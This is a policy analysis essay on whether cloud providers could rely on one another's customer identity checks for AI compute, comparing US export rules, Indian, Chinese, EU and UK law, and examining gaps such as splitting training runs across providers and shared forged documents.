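The longer a customer stays, the smaller the percentage saved by reliance. Suppose, for illustration, that the initial check costs $200, relying on another firm costs $40, and monitoring and updating cost $100 a year. For a customer who stays ten years, reliance reduces the total from $1,200 to $1,040, or by 13 per cent. For a customer who makes a single transaction and needs no monitoring, it reduces the cost from $200 to $40, or by 80 per cent. If this explanation is right, reliance should be most common among firms that deal with a customer once, such as estate agents and conveyancers working on the same sale, and less common among banks.

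Singapore's experience supports the second explanation. The utility did not require any bank to accept another bank's judgement, yet the savings from sharing documents were too small to pay for the utility. This evidence is not conclusive, because a utility has construction costs that an agreement between two banks doesn't. A better test would compare how often American banks use their safe harbour with how often British banks rely on one another under full liability. The FATF's ratings can't be used for this comparison because they assess the rules, not their use.

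The two explanations also reinforce each other. A bank that is liable for a check will want to see the passport copy and the ownership chart, even if the law lets it leave them with the other firm. Once it has them on file, checking them itself takes little extra work, so it has less reason to rely on the other firm. A safe harbour would remove liability as a reason to collect the documents, but the bank would still need the customer's details for monitoring.

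Both problems are smaller within a banking group, where the industry has asked for wider reliance. American banks complained in 2003 about having to identify the same customer again at each affiliate, and the Luxembourg bankers' association made a similar case to the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority in June 2026. Two subsidiaries can share a customer database, so the second has the customer's details as soon as it needs them. The relying subsidiary stays liable, but the group's owners bear the fine whichever subsidiary pays it, and the parent can correct the poor checks that led to it. An unrelated bank would have to negotiate for each of these advantages, often for only a few customers.

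## Whether foreign cloud providers are under duties that others could rely on

A bank may rely on another firm's customer check only if the law requires that firm to make the check and an authority supervises how it does so. Hardly any cloud provider meets both conditions. India and China require providers to identify their customers. The EU and the UK do not, and the United States proposed such a duty in 2024 but has not brought it into force. An American export rule of November 2026 does, however, require data centres outside the United States that hold advanced American chips to find out whether companies from China and certain other countries are behind their customers.

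Voluntary checks are no substitute for a legal duty. Large providers commonly verify a payment card and screen names against sanctions lists, and they may ask much more of a customer who wants thousands of chips. Suppose an American provider has checked the Rotterdam company that makes translation software and identified both of the siblings who own it. If no law required the check, no supervisor has looked at how the provider makes such checks, and the provider can stop making them at any time to save money. A French provider that relied on the check would be like a bank that relies on an unsupervised firm, which the FATF's Recommendation 17 does not allow.

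### The customer rule that Washington proposed in 2024

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring every American company that rents out computing infrastructure to run a Customer Identification Program (CIP). The main aim was to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers under false names, so the programme covered only foreign customers. Providers would still have had to question every customer to find out which ones were foreign. The proposal set no minimum size, so they would have had to check a student in Jakarta with a free trial account as well as a laboratory renting 20,000 chips.

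The provider would have recorded each foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means of payment and internet addresses. It would have done much the same for beneficial owners, defined as people who own at least 25 per cent of the customer or exercise substantial control over it. It would then have verified these identities and kept the records for two years after the account closed, whereas banks normally keep theirs for five. This comes close to the first two elements of customer due diligence but lacks the third, because the required information did not include what the customer wanted the computing power for.

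American providers also sell through foreign resellers, which deal directly with the end customers. Under the proposal, a provider would have had to ensure that each foreign reseller ran its own CIP. If Commerce asked for a copy of a reseller's written procedure, the provider would have had ten days to produce it. If the provider learned that a reseller was not following that procedure, it would have had to end the relationship.

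This has more in common with correspondent banking than with reliance. A relying bank has a duty to check a particular customer and uses another firm's work to fulfil it. The American provider's duty would have concerned the reseller's procedure, and the reseller would have checked its own customers. The provider would probably not have broken the rule if a reseller with a sound procedure had accepted one forged passport, but it would have broken the rule if it had kept selling to a reseller it knew to be careless.

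Commerce could have exempted providers and resellers that ran an approved programme for detecting and deterring abuse. Each exemption would have left other providers with fewer checks to rely on, because an exempt provider might have kept no identity records on its customers. There is still a reasonable case for exemptions, since a hacker with a good forged passport may be detected by what he does on the servers.

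The penalties came from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most US sanctions. A wilful violation can bring a fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison. The civil penalty is the greater of $250,000 (before adjustment for inflation) and twice the value of the transaction.

The proposal rested on two presidential orders. The first, from 2021, directed Commerce to require identity checks on foreign customers. The second, from 2023, added a duty to report foreigners who trained large AI models on American servers, and directed Commerce to make providers ensure that their foreign resellers verified identities. President Trump revoked the second order in January 2025. Commerce could in principle still finish the core of the rule under the 2021 order, but it has lost the express instruction behind the reseller provisions. Commerce does not appear to have issued a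 final rule, so American providers may still rent to foreign customers without a CIP.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Commerce has since used a different power, its control over chip exports, to impose new duties concerning foreign customers. The duties are in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that administers export controls. The rule took effect on 19 November.

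The rule responds to the gap that Egan and Heim described in 2023, which let Chinese companies rent the advanced chips that US export controls kept them from buying. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of such chips as data centres there supplied computing power to China.

A company now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre that it knows gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" (TPP). These are companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The embargoed countries are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS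 Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites the news site TechCrunch. The same report equates the threshold to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

That conversion is right to within rounding. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so:

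TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so roughly 330 of them reach the threshold. As chips improve, customers will be able to rent fewer of them without triggering the rule, unless the bureau raises the threshold.

The threshold is low by the standards of frontier AI. An H100's peak speed is roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second on the 16-bit numbers commonly used in training. Running for 90 days at 34 per cent of that peak, 760 H100s would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fiftieth of the 10²⁶ at which the United States once required developers to report a training run. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that an earlier rule, which the government never enforced and has now formally withdrawn, would have allowed low-volume export orders more than twice as large.

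The threshold also measures capacity, regardless of how long a customer uses it. A Chinese company that keeps 700 H100s running for four years will do far more computation than one that rents 1,000 for a week, but only the second exceeds the limit. Egan and Heim's 2023 threshold instead counted a customer's total computation. A provider applying the American rule does not need to know how long a customer has been running the chips, so its records may not contain the total that a scheme like Egan and Heim's would require.

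Several further provisions affect what a data centre must find out about its customers:

- The limit applies to "linked" data centres together, meaning sites that share resources and workloads as one system. A provider can't stay below it by dividing one customer's chips between two connected buildings.
- The rule covers later changes of use. If a data centre bought its chips lawfully and afterwards begins to rent more than the permitted amount to a restricted company, it needs a licence, even if the chips never move.
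- A data centre that used its chips only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that suggests products in an online shop, needs no licence for that use but must file a report.
- Data centres that already served restricted companies above the limit must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 if they want to continue.

The rule also extends to customers' customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that it covers a permitted customer that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or merely provides models to one. Suppose the Rotterdam company rents 1,000 H100s from its Japanese provider in Osaka. The company and its owners are Dutch, but it licenses its translation model to a publisher in Beijing. The Osaka provider may then need a licence. Even a perfect identity check, with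 the register extract and both siblings' passports, would not reveal the company's deal with the publisher.

A bank looks for a customer's beneficial owners, the people at the end of the ownership chain, whereas the licence requirement depends on where a company, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters. A Singapore company owned directly by two people in Shanghai has no parent company, so on a literal reading the requirement does not apply to it. Yet the due diligence under the same rule concerns any direct or indirect ownership or control by "persons" in the restricted countries, which would include the two owners. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the requirement itself as covering companies that individuals in those countries own or control. A cautious provider would record the owners'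 names and countries of residence as well as any parent company's address.

### What a chip supplier has to ask

Suppose an American server maker wants to sell 2,000 H100s to the Osaka provider. The new rule requires a licence for five countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), whatever the chips are for. Japan is not one of them, so the server maker only has to work out whether the Osaka provider will supply restricted companies above the limit.

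Under the rule, the server maker must obtain "sufficient information" about how the provider screens its customers, including how it identifies ownership or control from the restricted countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the bureau expects suppliers to keep records of the provider's checks and of whether the provider's customers have owners from those countries. When the sale needs no licence, the server maker must also tell the provider that a later change of use may require one.

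Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026) reports that foreign data centres, such as the Osaka provider's, must themselves carry out due diligence on customers who use the controlled chips. This is the first American rule that comes close to requiring cloud providers abroad to check their customers. But the rule depends on the hardware, so a provider that uses only Chinese-designed chips may fall outside it. A provider in Virginia that bought its chips at home apparently falls outside it too, because the rule governs exports and transfers within foreign countries.

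If the Osaka provider won't explain how it checks its customers, the bureau treats the refusal as a "red flag", or warning sign. The server maker is then presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it resolves the matter before shipping. The same applies if the provider is willing to answer but can't, perhaps because Japanese confidentiality rules or its own contracts prevent it. Without this presumption, a rule based on knowledge would give suppliers a reason not to ask.

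### If the data centre's answer is wrong

Now suppose the Osaka provider answers fully. It sends the server maker its written procedure, which requires staff to trace owners through every holding company, and it confirms that no customer has a restricted parent. But one customer, an animation studio, belongs to a company in Shenzhen through a holding company in the Cayman Islands, and a clerk stopped tracing at the Cayman company. The server maker ships the chips, and the studio rents 1,000 of them.

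The server maker has probably not broken the rule. It needed a licence only if it had "knowledge" of the prohibited use. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of that use, which the authorities can infer from a person's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts. The server maker asked and received a plausible answer, and nothing suggested that the answer was wrong. Its position would be much worse if the provider's records had listed a customer's owner as "not disclosed", because it would then have shipped despite an obvious gap in the information.

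Under the rule of ultimate responsibility, a bank in the server maker's place would be liable even if the file had looked complete. The server maker, as a chip supplier, is liable only for what it knew or deliberately avoided learning. In this respect the remote-access rule is closer to the American safe harbour for reasonable reliance. But that safe harbour covers reliance only on federally supervised institutions, while the server maker may depend on a data centre that no American agency regularly inspects.

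The server maker's position also resembles that of a correspondent bank offering a payable-through account. The bank has to satisfy itself that the respondent has checked the customers who use the account directly. The law firms' accounts of the remote-access rule do not suggest that a supplier must collect each customer's passport copies and ownership chart.

The Osaka provider is more exposed because it controls the chips. WilmerHale points out that the licence requirement applies to anyone who has the hardware, including a data centre operator that had no part in importing it. When the provider gives the studio access above the limit, the bureau treats this as a transfer of the chips within Japan. Liability here also depends on knowledge. If the clerk had no reason to doubt the Cayman company, the supplier and the provider may both have complied with the rule, even though a Chinese-owned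 company obtained 1,000 H100s. If he stopped because the next layer was tedious to trace, the provider would find it harder to claim ignorance.

Penalties are severe if the bureau can prove a violation. The Export Control Reform Act allows a civil penalty of $300,000, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. For 2,000 chips at an assumed $25,000 each, twice the value is $100 million. A wilful violation is a crime, with the same maximum fine and prison term as under the emergency powers act. The bureau can also cut a company off from American exports, which would be worse than any fine for a data centre operator that needs new chips every few years.

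### Whether another provider could build on the American rule

The rule gives data centres in many countries the same duty to the same American agency. Cloud providers would therefore avoid much of the difficulty that banks have in judging whether foreign rules are equivalent. If the French provider also holds advanced American chips, both it and the Osaka provider have to find out whether the Rotterdam company has a parent in a restricted country. Neither has to compare French and Japanese law to decide how far to rely on the other's answer.

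Supervision is the weak point, because the bureau issues licences, investigates and prosecutes but does not supervise the data centres' customer checks as Singapore's central bank supervises a Singapore bank. Its officials also need the host government's cooperation to inspect a site abroad. The bureau has some leverage to obtain it. It warns that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it lists import restrictions and tighter chip controls among the possible consequences. For the five countries that need licences for all such chips, National Law Review reports that the bureau will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement.

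This is a kind of country assessment, but it is mainly about keeping chips from prohibited recipients. A country could seize smuggled servers at its ports and still have nobody checking data centres' customer records. In Malaysia, for example, the trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA. Those figures could show that a site has more chips than its operator reports, but they would not identify who rents them.

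The legal basis is uncertain as well. The bureau had advised that a company providing computing capacity was not exporting anything, because it sent the user no goods, software or technology. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it express power over remote access. Congress has not passed the bill, so WilmerHale questions whether the bureau has authority for every part of the rule. The bureau may argue that it is only attaching conditions to the use of exported chips, as it has long done for other goods. If a court disagreed, data centres abroad could be freed from the duty that another provider was relying on.

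The government seems to have been divided over whether to issue the rule at all. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, at their direction, and WilmerHale reads that wording as a sign of disagreement. The text may also change, since the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites.

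Legal risk may also discourage data centres from answering honestly. According to WilmerHale, the bureau maintains that an existing rule already required a licence to export chips for a restricted company that would remotely use more than half of a data centre's computing power. Companies that broke this rule "should" report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about such past arrangements contestable, and National Law Review traces the supposed ban back to 2023. Whoever is right, a data centre with a large Chinese customer may now incriminate itself by giving its chip supplier a full answer. It therefore has a reason to describe that customer vaguely, and another provider that relied on its file would get the same vague description.

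### India and China

India comes closest to a general duty on cloud providers. In April 2022 its Computer Emergency Response Team, CERT-In, issued directions covering data centres and providers of cloud services, virtual private servers and virtual private networks (VPNs, which hide a user's internet address). These providers must record each customer's validated name, address and contact numbers, the dates of hire, the internet addresses used, the purpose of the hire and the customer's "ownership pattern". They must keep the records for at least five years after the customer leaves.

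The list includes purpose, which the American proposal of 2024 left out. The ownership entry is narrower than it sounds. CERT-In has explained that it means basic information about the type of customer, such as an individual, a partnership or a company, with brief details of the key managers. An Indian provider could therefore comply by recording the Rotterdam company as a Dutch limited company and naming its director, without tracing ownership through the Luxembourg holding company to the siblings.

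CERT-In responds to cyberattacks, so it can demand the records when it investigates an incident. Failure to comply can bring up to a year in prison or a fine of up to 10 million rupees (somewhat over $100,000). But CERT-In does not regularly examine whether providers validate names properly. A bank supervisor may find poor checks before anyone discovers a crime, whereas CERT-In will typically find them when it traces an attack to a customer with an invented identity.

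Several VPN companies responded to the directions by removing their servers from India in 2022 rather than record their users' names, and they served Indian customers from elsewhere. A data centre full of AI chips is much harder to move than a few rented servers, but customers who don't want to answer a provider's questions can rent computing power in another country the same day.

China enforces its rules more strictly but requires providers to ask customers fewer questions. Its 2017 Cybersecurity Law introduced a real-name requirement for services such as internet access and instant messaging. The Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law, in force since December 2022, expressly covers cloud services and server hosting. Providers must require customers to give their true identity when signing the contract, and must refuse service to those who won't. In serious cases the authorities can fine a provider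 up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and suspend its business or revoke its licence. Telecommunications regulators and the police both help enforce the rule.

Chinese law requires the provider to identify who signs up, but not to search for beneficial owners or ask what a customer will do with the computing power. If the Rotterdam company opened an account with a Chinese provider, the file would contain its registration details and perhaps a copy of its director's passport. Access to the file could also be a problem, because China restricts transfers of personal data abroad and forbids companies to give foreign law enforcement data stored in China without official approval. A French provider might obtain the passport copy and still be unable to promise its own supervisor the rest of the file.

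### The European Union and the United Kingdom

EU anti-money-laundering law does not count cloud providers among its obliged entities, the firms that must check their customers. The EU does regulate cloud providers' cybersecurity, under a 2022 directive known as NIS2. They must manage risks to their systems and report serious incidents, and the largest can face fines of €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An authority that enforces these duties may examine how a provider protects its customers' data without checking whether the provider knows who those customers are.

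The omission is probably not an oversight, because EU law imposes identity checks on other internet businesses. The same directive makes registries and registrars of internet domain names collect and verify details of the people who register them. The Digital Services Act makes online marketplaces obtain a trader's name, address, identification document and payment account before the trader can sell to consumers. The EU could copy these rules if it wanted identity checks for computing power. Its AI Act instead puts the duty on developers, who must notify the European Commission if they train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations. The data centre that supplied the chips has no corresponding duty to report or identify its customer.

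British law is much the same on this point. The Money Laundering Regulations do not cover cloud providers as such. The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require them to maintain security and report incidents, and the Information Commissioner's Office enforces these duties with fines of up to £17 million. Neither set of rules requires a London cloud provider to identify the person who rents its chips.

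Sanctions law in both the EU and Britain gives cloud providers some reason to ask who their customers are. A provider that supplies a sanctioned person may commit an offence, so it will normally compare customers' names with the official lists. But this comparison does not verify that customers gave their real names. A sanctioned arms dealer who registers under his cousin's name will pass the screen, and neither EU nor British law specifies which documents a cloud provider must examine to catch him.

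### Which pairs of countries would qualify

For one firm to rely on another's customer check in the banking sense, the other firm must be legally required to make the check and supervised for it, and the relying firm must have a duty of its own that the check can satisfy.

| | In force | Customer's identity | Owners | Purpose | Supervision of the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal of 2024 | No | Yes | Yes, from 25 per cent | No | Annual certification to Commerce |
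| US remote-access rule, for data centres abroad | Yes | Only as needed to find the parent | Links to restricted countries | Only for restricted uses | Licensing and investigation |
| India | Yes | Yes | Basic details | Yes | Records on demand |
| China | Yes | Yes | No | No | Regulators and police |
| EU | No such duty | – | – | – | – |
| UK | No such duty | – | – | – | – |

No pair of countries meets the banking conditions today. The French provider is free to accept a customer check from India, but only because EU law does not require it to check the customer at all. Accepting the check therefore satisfies no duty and gives the provider no legal protection. The same is true of a London provider, and of an American one at home.

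Of the countries compared, only India and China have general identification duties in force. On paper, an Indian provider's customer file would cover most of what a Chinese provider must know, since it includes a validated name and the customer's purpose. A Chinese file would not meet India's requirements because it lacks purpose and ownership details. But neither country's rules contain a reliance clause like Recommendation 17, and CERT-In's occasional demands for records are a poor substitute for supervision. Given relations between the two governments, it is also hard to imagine either accepting the other's checks on strategically important customers.

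Reliance would work better between two data centres outside the United States, if both hold American chips. The remote-access rule requires both the French and Osaka providers to look for restricted ownership. If the French provider has traced the Rotterdam company to its two Dutch owners, the Osaka provider might reasonably use that ownership chart. Because the rule depends on knowledge, an honest mistake in the chart would not necessarily put the Osaka provider in breach. It would be unwise to accept an assurance without supporting information, because the bureau treats missing information as a warning sign. It also could not rely on the French provider's answer about where the translation model is sold, since that may have changed. The arrangement would cover only whether a restricted company is behind the customer, and no authority in France or Japan would be responsible under this rule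 for ensuring that either provider had checked this properly.

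## What a borrowed identity check would leave unknown about a compute customer

If every country required its cloud providers to check their customers, and supervised the providers well, the French provider could trust the American provider's file to establish who the Rotterdam translation software company is. But the law might also require the French provider to know what the company runs, how much computing power it uses in total, or which other companies it works for. If the file lacks this information, that is not a reason to reject reliance when the French provider's own identity check would have missed it too.

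### What a provider can see once the chips are running

Banks rely on one another only for initial checks, while much of the concern about AI computing is about what happens afterwards. Heim and colleagues compared the information that providers hold by whether they already collect it and how easily a customer could falsify it:

| Information | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
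|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment card, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours rented | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use and network traffic of a group of machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, by running more slowly |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, by running more slowly |
| Code, training data and settings | No | – |

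An identity check relies mainly on the information in the first row, but the more reliable records accumulate only as the customer uses the machines.

A provider can often infer from power and network records whether a customer is training a large model. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate. The chips would exchange data among themselves in regular patterns and send little to the internet. Researchers have trained software to sort workloads by such signs, and one group's software could tell ten designs of AI model apart with 95 per cent accuracy on a public dataset of more than 3,000 workloads.

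Heim and colleagues doubted that this result would hold in a commercial data centre. The researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves, on a few hardware set-ups, and no customer was trying to disguise anything. Even 95 per cent accuracy may not be good enough. Suppose a provider runs 2,000 large jobs a year, 20 of which are training runs that it should report, and its software misclassifies 5 per cent of jobs of either kind. The software will flag 19 of the 20 training runs, along with 99 other jobs. Only about one flag in six will be correct, so the provider would have to question the flagged customers before reporting any of them.

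However good the software is, a provider without access to a customer's code and data cannot tell what material a model learns from or whether the developer has tested it for dangerous abilities. Heim and colleagues hoped that "confidential computing" would eventually let customers prove such facts without handing over the code, but the technique needs more development.

Customers can also keep data off the provider's network. Heim and colleagues suggested that traffic in and out of a data centre could help to show whether machines elsewhere had taken part in the same training run. But Shilov reports in *Malaysia investigates Chinese use of Nvidia-powered servers in the country* that in 2025 four people flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur, each with hard drives holding tens of terabytes of training data. Their employer had rented 300 servers there, with at most 2,400 Nvidia chips. A meter on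 the data centre's internet connection would not have recorded the data on those drives.

These limits would apply even if the French provider had checked the Rotterdam company itself. Under the banking model, the provider would have to monitor its own machines either way. It would also have to ask what the French account was for, because an American file that records only that the company runs a finished model would not help it judge a training run in France.

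### Three rentals below the threshold

A customer can also divide its work so that no provider sees enough to be concerned. Suppose providers must report any customer that uses 10²⁶ operations, the level in the revoked US order, and must look more closely at 50 per cent of that. The Rotterdam company rents 15,000 H100 chips from each of its American, French and Japanese providers for 90 days, and uses them at 34 per cent of their peak speed. Each provider's records show:

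15,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.34 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 4 × 10²⁵ operations

If a company buys 4 × 10²⁵ operations from each of three cloud providers, each provider has supplied only 40 per cent of the 10²⁶ threshold, so none of them has to do anything. Together they have supplied 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which puts the company over the threshold.

This matters only if the company uses all three rentals to train one model. It could use them at the same time, but the three distant data centres would then have to exchange data fast enough to work together. It would be simpler to use them in turn, saving the partly trained model at the end of each rental and loading it at the next provider. The saved copy might take up several terabytes, which a courier could carry in luggage.

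Heim and colleagues proposed to catch customers who move between providers by tracking the speed of computation as well as the total. Reaching 10²⁶ operations in 90 days requires about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ a second. If the Rotterdam company rented 45,000 chips for 30 days from each provider in turn, it would stay at 40 per cent of the total with each one, but it would exceed that speed and attract attention. With 15,000 chips, it would stay well below both limits, but the training would take nine months instead of three. A lower speed limit would catch the slower version, but it would also flag every customer that rented 15,000 chips for a weekend.

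A shared customer identifier would help only if somebody also added up the customer's usage across providers. Many financial firms already identify companies by a 20-character code, the Legal Entity Identifier, and all three providers could record the Rotterdam company's code. Each would still know only about its own 40 per cent. If the siblings who own the company rented through three separate companies, the providers would have to link three codes through the common owners.

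Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, suggested a way for providers to compare customers without showing each other their whole customer lists. It is called private set intersection. In one common version, the American provider converts each customer's code into a number *h* and raises it to a secret power *a*, while the French provider does the same with a secret power *b*. They exchange the results, and each raises the other's numbers to its own power. A customer on both lists then produces the same number twice, because:

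(hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ

The providers do this with arithmetic that makes it impractical to recover *h*, so they learn nothing about customers they don't share. But the method needs exact matches. A shared code matters because two spellings of a company's name would produce unrelated numbers.

Heim and Egan wanted providers to compare customers that were approaching the threshold. If "approaching" meant reaching 50 per cent of the threshold, no provider would list the Rotterdam company. If providers listed every customer above 10 per cent, the company could still stay hidden by splitting its work among at least 11 providers, but this would be slow and awkward because each would require a separate contract and a separate transfer of the model.

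The American remote-access rule of November 2026 has a similar gap, because it adds up a restricted company's chips only within one data centre or a linked group. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of three unrelated providers, 2,100 in total, apparently without any of the three needing a licence, even if they all knew exactly who the customer was.

Splitting therefore gets around separate identity checks as easily as shared ones. Reliance might even make splitting a little easier to notice, since three providers that worked separately might never find out about each other. If the French and Japanese providers ask the American one for its file, each of the three learns that the company has an account elsewhere, and the French and Japanese files are copies of the same ownership chart.

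### One forged document, three accounts

Reliance makes some mistakes worse. Suppose a company that is hiding its real owner needs accounts at all three providers, perhaps to split a training run, and each provider's check misses 10 per cent of such companies. If the three checks fail independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. If the French and Japanese providers rely on the American check, the company gets all three accounts whenever that check misses it, which is 10 per cent of the time, or a hundred times as often.

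That comparison is unfair to reliance, because checks don't fail independently. If a forged register extract is good enough to deceive a clerk in Virginia, it may well deceive one in Paris too. Other mistakes, such as skipping a page, are less likely to happen three times. Let *d* be the share of evaders whose papers would deceive every provider, and *e* the chance that a single check misses one of the others. Then:

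missed by one check: d + (1 − d)e

missed by all three: d + (1 − d)e³

If each check still misses 10 per cent overall, the results are:

| Share of evaders whose papers deceive everyone (*d*) | Pass three separate checks | Pass one shared check |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 2% | 2.1% | 10% |
| 6% | 6.0% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

Repeating the check catches nearly all careless mistakes but hardly any good forgeries. *d* is probably highest among the customers governments worry about most, since a state-backed company can afford convincing papers. The second and third checks may add little against these customers.

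The 10 per cent figure for a shared check also holds only if the evader gets one attempt. A provider that refuses an applicant has no completed check for others to rely on, so the applicant can start again elsewhere. With three independent checks, the chance that at least one provider accepts the evader is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent. Under reliance, the other two providers could then open accounts based on that one acceptance. Providers would have to share refusals as well as approvals to prevent this.

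An evader can also choose its first provider carefully. Suppose it can also apply to one in a fourth country, where checks miss 60 per cent of evaders. If the American, French and Japanese providers each make their own check, the evader's chance of getting all three accounts can't exceed 10 per cent, the share that the strictest of them misses. If they all rely on a check from the fourth country, its chance rises to 60 per cent, because it only has to pass the laxest check. A chain of reliance can hide that weak check, because the Osaka provider may accept a file from a respectable French provider without knowing that the French provider borrowed it.

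Even without reliance, an evader could rent chips in a country with weak customer checks. But that country may have few advanced chips. Reliance would let the evader pass a check there and use the resulting file to rent chips in France or Japan.

Defenders of reliance can answer that one thorough check may be better than three hasty ones. Three providers are unlikely to each commission an intelligence report on a customer's owners, but they might share the cost of one. If that reduced the share of evaders missed from 10 to 3 per cent, the shared check would beat three ordinary ones whenever *d* was above about 3 per cent. This answer works only if the provider making the check has a reason to spend the extra money and the others refuse files from countries with poor checks. Even then, all three accounts depend on a single check, which is the most direct objection to reliance itself.

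### A check made for a different law

Even a perfect check may have been designed to establish something else. A banking check, for example, is meant to identify a customer's owners and may not record where the customer is headquartered, which the American chip rule depends on. A check designed to prevent cybercrime may mainly test whether the name and means of payment are genuine.

Apex Enterprise Solutions is a Singapore company that belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026) reports, from Singapore's company register, that Apex's immediate parent is Cloud Intelligence (Cayman) Holding. Its ultimate parent is Alibaba Group Holding, also incorporated in the Cayman Islands. A bank that traced this chain could normally stop at Alibaba Group Holding, because FATF rules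 don't require it to identify the shareholders of a listed company with proper disclosure duties. Its file might then contain a Singapore company, two Cayman companies and no natural person who owned Apex. If the clerk recorded only where each company was incorporated, the ownership section might not mention China.

Most clerks will know that Alibaba is run from Hangzhou, but they may not recognise a smaller Chinese group with the same structure. A French provider that borrowed a file on such a group would have to look up the parent's headquarters itself, which should take a few minutes if the ownership chart is right.

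Other gaps take more work to fill. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) lists questions that follow from the American rule, including who ultimately benefits from the computing and whether an intermediary is involved. A good banking file usually identifies the customer's parent company, but it wouldn't normally list the customer's own AI clients.

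A customer's file can't contain answers that depend on the provider. *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that Nvidia told data centre operators in November 2026 that 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. Under that condition, an operator would have to look at its existing customers to determine whether it can accept another Chinese one.

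A French provider that made its own check with a banking questionnaire would miss the same things, so the difficulty comes from using a check designed for one law to satisfy another. The second provider can still borrow the name, registration and ownership chart, and ask the customer for the rest.

### Restricted companies that rented chips abroad

Journalists reported several cases in 2025 and 2026 in which Chinese companies obtained, or may have obtained, advanced American chips through companies in other countries. Many of these arrangements appeared lawful when the parties made them, so the providers had little reason to refuse. The cases are still useful for asking which check would have revealed the Chinese company:

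| Chinese company and its supplier | Customer's name | Ultimate parent | Whom the customer works for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, through Aolani | Enough | Not needed | Not needed |
| INF Tech, through Indosat | Enough | Not needed | Not needed |
| Alibaba's Apex, through Megaspeed | Not enough | Enough | Not needed |
| Tencent, through Datasection | Probably not enough | Probably not enough | Enough, if answered truthfully |

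TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* reports that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through a local cloud company, Aolani, in a project worth more than $2.5 billion. Nvidia said it had no objection. An identity check would only have confirmed that the customer was ByteDance, which everyone involved already knew. On the measure used in the November 2026 rule, which came later, those chips amount to about 1.3 billion units of processing performance, more than 100 times the new limit.

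The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat also knew who its client was. According to PC Gamer's *The WSJ says it's tracked how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips ended up*, Indosat bought servers with about 2,300 chips for around $100 million after securing INF Tech, an AI start-up in Shanghai, as a client. PC Gamer writes that the servers went to China, but Indosat's chief executive spoke of serving INF as he would any customer from outside Indonesia, which sounds more like a rental.

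Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell's $3.6 billion deals* describes internal documents, reviewed by Reuters, from a Singapore company called Megaspeed. They record $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware in 2024 and 2025. Apex was the customer in some of the largest, including a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems, under an agreement to supply computing power from data centres abroad. Alibaba was one or two steps away from the contract, and a provider that read Apex's entry in the Singapore register would have found it the same day. But the documents do not show who ultimately used the chips or whether anyone in China had remote access to them, and a correct ownership chart would not have settled either question.

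The United States put Apex and Megaspeed on a trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, over concerns that equipment might reach unauthorised users. Alibaba denies that Apex diverted chips in breach of US restrictions, and Megaspeed says it complies with the law. If a provider had borrowed a clean file on Apex the day before the listing, that file would have been out of date the next day, so a provider that relies on another firm's checks has to keep screening names itself.

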